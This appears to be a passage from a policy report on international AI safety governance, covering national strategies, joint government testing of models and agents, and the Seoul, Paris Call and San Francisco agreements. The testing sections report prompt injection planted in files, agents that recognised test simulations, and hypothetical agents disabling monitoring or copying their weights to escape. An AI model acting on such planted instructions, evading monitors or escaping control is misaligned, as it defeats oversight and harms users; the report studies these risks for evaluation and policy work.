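Canada is trying to gain influence by owning part of the industry. In 2026 the government launched a national strategy, "AI for All", and announced a C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian developer. It has not replaced an AI bill that lapsed in January 2025, and relies on voluntary agreements such as the Paris Call. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier but had not told the police. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that anyone who wants to know how well voluntary standards work should ask the families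 there. The stake in Cohere gives Canada a domestic supplier, but no control over when OpenAI alerts the police.

India's main asset is its enormous number of users. Its November 2025 AI governance guidelines advise against a new AI law for now and rely on existing statutes. Its safety institute spreads its work across several research centres. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit and tightened its internet rules, requiring labels on AI-generated media and faster removal of unlawful content. The new rules address deepfakes but do not cover dangerous capabilities in frontier models. India could require safety tests for entry to its market, but so far it has prioritised wider access to AI.

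Singapore has a small market, so it makes itself useful by offering testing tools and a meeting place. It opened a sandbox for evaluating generative AI in 2023, and in 2025 it published the Singapore Consensus, a list of safety research priorities with input from researchers from both China and the United States. In January 2026 it issued a voluntary framework for AI agents, advising companies to limit what an agent can access and to keep a person accountable for its actions.

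Australia considered mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, then dropped the idea in its December 2025 national plan. It set up an AI safety institute instead, which signed a memorandum with Britain's AISI in May 2026. The two institutes will share findings on frontier capabilities, study new risks and develop good practice for testing, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). The agreement can help a new institute learn quickly, but if Britain loses access to a model, Australia may lose the findings too. A major healthcare breach later in 2026 increased the pressure on Australia to do more at home.

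### How ready are 24 countries?

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 assessment is the broadest comparison. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined 24 countries, including all those in this section, using public evidence up to 31 August 2026. They placed each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions: institutions, technical evaluation, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements".

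| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements | What the assessors looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | 16 of 24 | National AI standards, participation in international standard-setting, certification and regular updates |
| Red teaming and safety audits | Fewer than 40% | Published tests of models and agents, assessment before deployment, official guidance |
| Incident reporting | 6 of 24 | A reporting channel, legal duties to report, coverage of near misses, records of cases handled |
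| Deployment controls | 5 of 24 | Approval or risk-reduction rules, ways to suspend a system, actual use of them since 2024 |

Countries did best where they could make progress through formal documents alone. A standards body can adopt an international text without confronting any company, but a country reaches the top two tiers for deployment controls only if an authority has restricted or suspended a system. There was a similar gap in cooperation, where fourteen countries had stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies but only seven had them for sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises.

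The tiers can be easy to reach. On laws and policies, a country can reach the second-highest tier with a bill before its legislature and one investigation of an AI product. A law like Japan's, which imposes no legal obligations, would also count. On red teaming, a country can qualify because its institutions have published good tests, even if no law lets them require developers to hand over a model. The results are therefore a better measure of whether a country has started preparing than of whether it could stop a dangerous release.

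The assessors recorded a "no" when they found nothing in their listed sources, so a country with a poor government website would look less prepared than it is. They did not count general cybersecurity laws that did not mention AI, although such a law might require a hospital to report an AI-enabled attack. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income and only three are lower-middle- or low-income, so the shares do not describe the world as a whole.

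Authorship is another reason to read the assessment with care. Zeng works at Renmin University and leads Beijing-AISI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh is at the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference's own staff. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, as well as the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a European non-profit. The conference also has official backing in China, whose premier, Li Qiang, opened its November summit (Tao and Yin, 2026, *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*). But the assessors declined to rank countries, and they published their criteria, so critics can check individual judgements.

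### Could middle powers change what developers do?

Middle powers are countries that have substantial economies and diplomatic influence but cannot dominate a field alone. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada. In December The National reported that Britain wanted to use its G20 presidency to build a "coalition of the willing" on regulation.

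The first argument for such a coalition is that frontier developers spend vast sums on computing and need foreign customers to recover the money. A company might abandon one medium-sized market to avoid an unwelcome test, but it would find it much harder to abandon Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU together. Developers would also save money, because one shared set of tests costs less than five separate ones.

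Several middle powers also control parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory in AI servers, and Japan supplies essential materials.

Sceptics reply that the United States has much more to withhold. Five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters. If middle powers blocked a model, their own hospitals and businesses would lose it first, while American competitors kept using it. Washington could also retaliate with tariffs or export controls. Withholding supply-chain goods would hurt the governments' own exporters. The National reports that a proposal to tighten China's access to chips has already met opposition in the Netherlands. Kendall herself stressed that work with Britain's peers should not weaken its relationship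 with the United States.

The sceptics are mostly right about training, because an American developer can build a model and use it internally without needing anything from a British or Japanese regulator. The coalition has a better chance of influencing the terms of sale. Its members could require developers to report incidents, disclose test results and give evaluators access before selling to their citizens. The EU already has laws of this kind, but most other members would have to pass them first. Until they did, they would rely on voluntary cooperation, as AISI does now. Narayan attributed the institute's renewed access in October to "the conversations we've had".

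## How do governments test frontier models together?

Government institutes mostly test unreleased frontier models alone, and occasionally in pairs. Nine countries and the European Union also belong to a network that has run three joint exercises, mostly on models anyone could download. The exercises were meant to show whether testers in different countries would get the same results from the same model, and at first the testers often got different results. None of the main frontier AI laws requires a government to accept another country's results.

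### From access to consequences

Institutes in Britain and the United States test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that evaluators may examine a company's safety procedures as well as its model's capabilities and behavior.

The developer and the institute's government see the results first. Allied governments may get a briefing, and the public may get a summary or nothing. If the model is very good at hacking, the developer might make it refuse certain requests from ordinary users. If it lies to the testers, the developer might disclose this or postpone the release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that developers can use evaluations to repeatedly test and fix a model before deciding whether to release it.

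In the EU, the Commission can demand access to models for testing and restrict them in response to the results. If testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the Commission could insist on a fix, while British testers would have to persuade the company or ask ministers to put pressure on it.

### The network and its new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) builds on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit six months earlier.

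In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change as reflecting long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. Britain and the United States had both already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes, so the new name probably also made the network easier for Washington to support.

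China has never been a member of the network. It did not sign the Seoul statement, and when the network began, it had no single institute to represent it. The network has still tested models in Mandarin, with help from Singapore and Australia, and its members can download Chinese open-weight models without the Chinese government's permission. They have no similar way to examine China's closed models or to compare their methods with those of Chinese testers. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for countries to coordinate evaluations to produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", which would be difficult without some link between the network and China.

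### November 2024: one model, three sets of scores

Just before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that were already too easy to reveal much about a leading model, because they wanted to study the testing itself. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores:

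| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, all three testers showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. They shared their code and logs and found that the scores differed because their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and because they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning.

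The gap in reading comprehension scores came from deliberate choices about how to prompt the model. The Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. Reading comprehension was measured by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer it gives). If a law had set a threshold of 80 on this score, the same model would have been above it in the American test and below it in the British one.

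### February 2025: ten languages

For the Paris summit, the network tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, on questions about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to bypass safeguards. Institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK also took part. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers reviewed the answers.

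*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Results were usually slightly worse in other languages than in English. The models did worse in English on privacy, however, so a government can't assume that English results are the best case. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to bypass them.

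A third AI model also graded the answers. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test, and the tested model explained what the test would need. The AI grader accepted the answer because it was factual and included warnings, but the human reviewers rejected it because it seemed to help the user carry out the test. An institute that relied on AI grading alone would have overestimated the safeguards.

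Britain led a separate strand on hacking. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) notes that the members agreed on prompts in advance this time and all used Inspect, a British software tool, which made the results quicker to review.

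### July 2025: agents

The third exercise accompanied a meeting in Vancouver and tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the same nine participants as in the language tests. The United States is not among them, although the testers used an American version of Cybench.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could not transfer real money.

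The larger agent, a closed model, passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller open-weight one passed about 23%. The best results in the earlier exercise with chat models were about 99%. A low score did not always mean dangerous behaviour, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. For example, Canada's team found that agents often completed harmful tasks in English but only partly completed them in Farsi, because they struggled with the translated tools. The team expects these agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

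The human reviewers sometimes disagreed, and the national teams' chapters give different English pass rates for the larger agent, 57% from Canada and 60% from France. The two AI graders were less reliable. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that they disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average, and they were usually too lenient.

In the hacking tests, the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on 79 easier tasks. Each tester changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than the instructions or tools. Raising the limit on how much text the models could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. The models ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what they could do.

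The testers also changed "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. The detailed analysis in Seah and colleagues' report shows that Model E did worse at high temperatures, but the summary attributes this result to Model F. A foreign institute that relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model, which is a good reason to share the underlying data as well as the conclusions.

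### What the members have agreed on

Since then, the network has concentrated on written guidance. In February 2026 it published a list of areas of consensus on automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas. They include deciding what to measure before starting, publishing enough detail for others to repeat the work, checking transcripts for errors, stating how uncertain the results are, and considering different languages and cultures.

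Members left five questions open:

- whether a test should start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause real harm
- what evaluators should prioritise when money, time and staff are short
- which details to publish and which to withhold
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and controls, as well as the model inside it

The consensus areas also don't set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, so two governments could follow every recommendation, get the same result and still make opposite decisions.

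In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It gives detailed advice on elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do, for instance by improving its instructions. Poor elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. The document does not cover agents, adversarial testing of safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, or how to interpret results. These subjects are among the most important for catastrophic risk, but also the hardest to standardise. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will focus particularly on agents next.

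### Testing in pairs

The British and American institutes agreed to work together in April 2024, before the network existed. Late that year they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. These tests had more bearing on release decisions than the network's exercises did, because the developers could still act on the results. But the partnership does not guarantee either side access. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked for models to be held back from British testers.

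South Korea and Singapore have run a narrower joint test, described by Singapore AISI, of whether agents can do routine office and customer service work without leaking data. Across 12 realistic tasks, agents sometimes finished the job but mishandled information. An agent might, for example, answer a customer's question correctly but attach another customer's file, a leak that a test scoring only the answer would miss.

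### Accepting another country's results

Suppose the British institute tests whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon and concludes that the model's safeguards are adequate. The EU AI Office would like to rely on that conclusion instead of repeating the test.

Brussels would first need to know that the methods were comparable, and that both institutes had tested the same version of the model with the same safeguards switched on. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep scoring rules identical when they compare models, but allows instructions to differ when they want to find each model's best performance. Brussels would therefore need the instructions, the number of attempts and the transcripts as well as the final score. According to ABC Color, the Paris Call would build on the network's work and put non-sensitive results in a common public repository. That would help with comparison,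 but the details Brussels most needs about a chemical weapons test are likely to be too sensitive to include.

The AI Office would also want to repeat part of the test. It could do so freely if the model were open-weight, but for a closed model it would need the developer to provide the same version, and the developer's agreement with the British government might not allow the British to share what they found.

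Secrecy makes joint testing harder. The developer wants to protect its technology, and both governments want to keep dangerous chemical knowledge from spreading. The test questions must also stay secret, because a model trained on them can score well without the underlying skill. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the American testing centre and kept private for this reason. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has also opened a testing service that keeps its data away from developers.

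Canada's institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and methods while withholding dangerous datasets and ways to defeat safeguards. When results depend on withheld material, a small team from both institutes could run the test together in a secure facility. Team members would need security clearances that both governments accept.

Legal authority is the least ready. Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU to carry out conformity assessments of high-risk AI systems. The Act's rules on general-purpose models contain no such arrangement. The Commission could treat a British test as evidence, but it would still have to reach its own decision. It would also be relying on an institute that has no statutory power to demand a second test if the first proved inadequate. The United States and the EU accept each other's inspections of medicine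 factories, but they began doing so only after spending years assessing each other's inspectors, who already had legal powers.

Governments could start by accepting one another's warnings. A mistaken British warning that led the AI Office to delay a model would only lose the developer some time, whereas a mistaken clearance that led it to approve one could result in deaths. A warning is also easier to check than a clearance, since a second institute only has to reproduce the dangerous behaviour that the first one found.

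### Can the tests be trusted?

Critics argue that tests miss dangerous behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very hard to generalise results beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford University, said that results become less certain as testers move from a model to a full system and then to several interacting agents. The network's own July 2025 exercise supports these critics. Some agents seemed to recognise that they were in a simulation. One followed an instruction to create a fake identity and apply for a US social security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly".

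Testers can reduce the problem by making tasks more realistic and reading an agent's reasoning as well as its final answer, but a clean result still doesn't prove that a model is safe. A bad result is more informative, because a model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it has the skill, even if the test missed other things.

The other common objection is that testers depend on developers' goodwill. NPR found that outside evaluators have less power than developers and may have conflicts of interest. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to host several independent evaluation organisations. It says developers should not own these organisations, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings. It also says evaluators should disclose their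 methods, findings and access.

The letter is about outside organisations working inside companies, but government institutes could adopt the rule on disclosing access immediately. A foreign regulator could then tell whether a clean result came from two months with an unprotected model or three days with the public version. Voluntary testing has given governments practical experience they would have lacked had they waited for legislation. But disclosure does not help when a developer refuses to provide a model. Only a legal right of access, such as the AI Office's, can address that, and most of the network's members lack one.

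## What have the AI summits, the G7 and the Paris Call committed governments to?

The AI summits, the G7 and the Paris Call have committed governments to research, shared evaluation methods and warnings about incidents. No government has used them to accept a binding limit on what its developers may build. The promises easiest for outsiders to check came from companies at the Seoul summit in 2024.

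### The summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

| Summit | Who signed the main texts | What they agreed on severe risk | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | AI could cause catastrophic harm, and countries should study the danger together | No major AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers from 27 countries and the EU | Governments would work on thresholds for severe risk | China |
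| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Safety was one priority among many | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and international organisations | "Secure and trusted AI" was one of seven themes | No major AI power |

At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023), they agreed to identify risks, build a common understanding of them and collaborate on research. They also stressed the need for safety tests. The United States and China could both sign because the declaration required neither to change anything at home. On the second day, a smaller group without China agreed with leading developers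 that governments should help test new models before and after release.

The ministers in Seoul were more precise, naming capabilities that worried them, such as helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or evading human oversight through deception or self-replication. They also aimed to propose shared thresholds, before the next summit, for when a capability becomes a severe risk. China attended but did not sign their statement. The Paris statement that followed contained no thresholds, and governments still have not agreed on any.

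France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda. In the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, published by the Prime Minister's Office (2025), signatories promised to narrow digital divides, study AI's effects on jobs and energy use, and support a platform for public-interest AI. They praised the earlier summits' work on safety but added little to it. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 signatory countries, while Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reported 61. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes China and India.

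The United States and Britain gave different reasons for refusing. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that AI would not bring a new industrial revolution if governments stopped its creators from taking risks, Aktuálně.cz reports. He wanted rules that helped the technology develop, and he offered other countries a partnership. A British government spokesperson said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, the subject that had brought governments to Bletchley.

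The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, even though the leader of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had told the summit that the US totally rejected global governance of AI. These positions are compatible because the declaration was voluntary and dealt mainly with access, growth and skills. Companies at the summit separately pledged to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages, but neither pledge concerned catastrophic risk.

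Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Ministers could use it to return to the thresholds they left unfinished after Seoul. But the last two hosts chose broader agendas, and Britain plans to seek its own agreement through the G20 that November. Japan also wants to hold an AI summit. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the idea when he met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi in April 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

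### How well did companies keep the Seoul commitments?

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories included American, European, Korean, Emirati and Chinese developers. They promised to:

- assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development and use
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards
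- explain what they would do if a model reached a threshold
- refuse to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds
- publish a safety framework covering these points before the Paris summit
- explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks

The framework is the easiest promise to check, because it had a deadline and anyone can see whether the document exists. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published one. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI were among those that had not. xAI's framework was a draft that covered only future models. Compliance with even this simple promise was therefore about 60%, although the deadline probably led some companies to publish sooner.

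It is harder to tell whether companies followed their frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, published a model card about three weeks later, and published a fuller one after that. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments on transparency. Google replied that it was meeting them. The commitments set no deadline for publishing results after a release, and they gave no one the job of settling such disputes.

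Companies can also weaken the promise to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first check that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would announce the change. This has some logic, since a careful developer that stops alone may lose the market to a careless one. But if every developer adopts the same clause, one careless release could lead them all to relax their safeguards.

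Legislators later turned several of the promises into law. California's law covers safety frameworks, the EU's Code of Practice covers risk tiers, and South Korea's AI Basic Act covers risk assessment. The promise to stop has had less success. California's law would let a company that included such a promise in its framework delete it later, as long as it published the new version and its reasons. The EU is stricter, because the AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model regardless of what the developer's framework allows.

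### The Hiroshima Process and the OECD reports

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and that October agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 broad actions, including testing models before release, reporting their limits and protecting them from theft. It is voluntary and open to companies outside the G7.

In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting framework so that outsiders could see what companies were doing under the code. A company fills in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions cover seven areas:

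- how the company identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages risks and protects information
- what it tells the public about its systems
- how it organises internal oversight and handles incidents
- how it labels or traces AI-generated content
- what safety research it funds
- how its work serves wider human interests

The OECD's September 2025 analysis covered 20 organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and some much smaller firms. The large technology companies generally used more advanced methods, such as adversarial testing and AI tools that search for faults. Outside that group, methods for tracing AI-generated content were still at an early stage. Some organisations said filling in the questionnaire had helped their departments coordinate and clarify who was responsible for what.

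A foreign regulator can use the reports to find out whether a developer has a process for handling incidents, and can then ask better questions. The reports are less useful for judging how dangerous a model is, because companies describe themselves in their own words and the OECD does not audit their answers. A developer could accurately report that it runs biological tests without revealing that its latest model did alarmingly well on them.

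Governments still treat the process as a basis for further work. In April 2026 France and Japan reaffirmed it and agreed to coordinate more closely through the G7, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Two months later, France hosted the G7 summit in Evian, where leaders met the heads of AI companies on 17 June. The clearest result was continuing talks between the two groups. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the November meeting in Paris as a continuation of those talks, and the Paris Call lists the "G7 Evian AI meeting" among its foundations.

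### What the Paris Call's signatories agreed to do

Macron chaired the meeting on 9 November 2026, with about 50 participants, many of them on video. Compared with the 2025 Paris statement, the Call is short on digital divides and much more detailed about dangerous models. The full text, as the Government of the Netherlands published it, combines firm promises with much softer ones:

| Subject | What signatories agreed | What they left open |
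|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | To establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | The level of risk at which a developer must stop |
| Public repository | To publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared repository | Who will run it, and who decides what is sensitive |
| Early warning | To share information and align how they classify incidents | Deadlines, and whether to create a new mechanism |
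| Shutdown | Developers will build ways to halt model operations within their control | Models that others have copied or downloaded |
| Liability | Governments recognise that the law must clarify responsibility for large-scale damage | Who pays, and in which country's courts |

The common framework is meant to cover cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories want to build it with help from the network of government testers. Members of that network have sometimes got different scores when testing the same model.

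The repository could hold test results, risk assessments and testing methods. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* suggests that a standard format would be clearer than the cryptic warnings companies often give about their own models. A hospital choosing between two models could then compare their non-sensitive results directly.

The signatories saw value in sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm" as well as information about accidents that have already happened. Such signals could include an agent's failed attempt to disable its monitoring. Yet the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Call does not specify whom a Canadian developer should contact about such a signal, or how quickly.

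The shutdown promise is the strongest one the developers made. It covers training and internal use, where it is unclear how far the EU AI Act applies. However, it covers only operations the developer controls. If an agent copied its model's weights to a stranger's server, a switch in the developer's data centre would stop the original but not the copy. The promise is therefore useful mainly in the early stages of an escape.

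Open-weight models create a similar difficulty. Developers acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", which means altering a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. But they did not agree to withhold any model for that reason, and they stressed the benefits of open weights for research. The signatories include Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face, which all depend to some extent on open models.

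The commitments on outside testing have limits. All signatories committed to strict compliance with standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, with independent evaluation. But developers promised to support outside evaluators only "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements. In countries with no mandatory standards for frontier models, such as Canada, the promise of strict compliance requires little of companies.

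Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers who report systemic risks. A ministry could set up a basic channel without waiting for an international body, though protecting employees from dismissal may require legislation.

### Who signed the Paris Call?

Official sources disagree on the number of governments and companies. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister's office lists six governments and ten companies.

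| | On both lists | On one list only |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom (Dutch list) |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Sakana AI (Canadian list) |

All three disputed governments took part in the meeting, so the Dutch list may have counted participants as signatories. Al Bayan reports that leaders of eight countries joined the French president, while six countries, including France, signed. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) reports that the British prime minister joined a call. The three governments may also have signed after Canada published its list, since the text remained open. Until they confirm that they signed, six is the safer count. The Canadian list also includes four civil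 society groups: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign. Google, Meta and China did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Al Bayan notes that the list of participants included no official EU representative, although the EU has the strongest powers over frontier models of any authority in Europe.

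### Is the Paris Call worth having without enforcement?

The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it set no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, the Canadian law professor, told Global News that he had nothing against the Call's contents, but objected that no regulator would follow up and that voluntary promises had failed before. The Seoul record supports him, since by METR's count eight of the 20 companies still had no published framework after the deadline.

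Many of the same governments had recently supported something stronger. In September, 20 countries issued a statement at the UN urging members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crossed a capability threshold. They included Canada, Finland and Norway (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The Paris Call refers to a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" from that period but proposes no such institution. Its drafters may have left this out to get companies to sign, or to keep US participation possible.

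Supporters of the Paris Call can point out that governments and AI developers signed the same text, so each can hold the other to it. For example, OpenAI could ask why Canada had not opened its whistleblower channel, and Canada could ask to see how OpenAI would shut down a model during training. ABC Color reports that the French presidency describes the Call as the first declaration to gather commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response, which overstates its novelty because companies had already made commitments in Seoul.

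The Call can also help future legislation, because parliaments find it easier to require something that leading companies have already said they can do, as California did with safety frameworks. This is a good argument for the parts on shutdown and incident reporting, but a weaker one for liability, where governments only recognised a problem that their own legislatures have to solve. The main test of the Call will be whether signatories build the repository and name the officials who receive warnings, which they can do without a treaty.

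### The San Francisco Declaration

Six days after the Paris meeting, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on technology supply chains. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists the other signatories as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Jacob Helberg, an American official, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

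The signatories want to protect the "sensitive technologies" behind advanced AI, including software, materials and knowledge, and the infrastructure its supply chains need, such as ports, power supplies and computer networks. They agreed to cooperate against theft and smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They also want to depend less on suppliers that could use trade to coerce them. Five proposed working groups would cover pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chain cooperation, secure supply hubs, and the security and resilience of AI.

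Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Under the Paris Call, the developer should disclose the risk, support outside evaluation where appropriate, and help warn others. Under the San Francisco Declaration, the main task would be to stop a foreign government or criminal from stealing the model. Both tasks are necessary. A thief could remove the model's safeguards, but even perfect protection against theft would not stop a customer from misusing the model or an agent from escaping on its own.

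The two kinds of agreement also need different members. A pact against theft can work among allies, who have little reason to invite the countries they suspect of stealing. A pact to reduce AI risk leaves a large gap if it excludes any country with a frontier developer. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the San Francisco Declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, in VOA's paraphrase.

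Governments that join both kinds of pact will have to decide how much to share. Safety officials need other countries to know about failed tests and near misses, but security officials may want to keep these details secret because they reveal how a model works. Japan and Britain already face this choice because both signed in San Francisco and took part in the Paris talks. The working group on pro-innovation policy could create a second conflict if the United States used it to argue against mandatory testing. Agreement should be easier in the group on security and resilience, because protecting model weights from theft serves both safety and security.

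## What do the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the World AI Cooperation Organization do?

The United Nations has a scientific panel that assesses AI and a yearly meeting where every member state can discuss how to govern it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has a treaty on AI. The World AI Cooperation Organization is a Chinese initiative, and 29 countries have signed its founding agreement. The UN bodies reach many countries that have no frontier developer and don't belong to the network of government testers. But they cannot inspect a model or stop a company from releasing one, so their influence depends on what governments do with their advice.

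### Resolution 79/325

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the resolution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals and do not represent their governments.

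The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and those appointed must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures.

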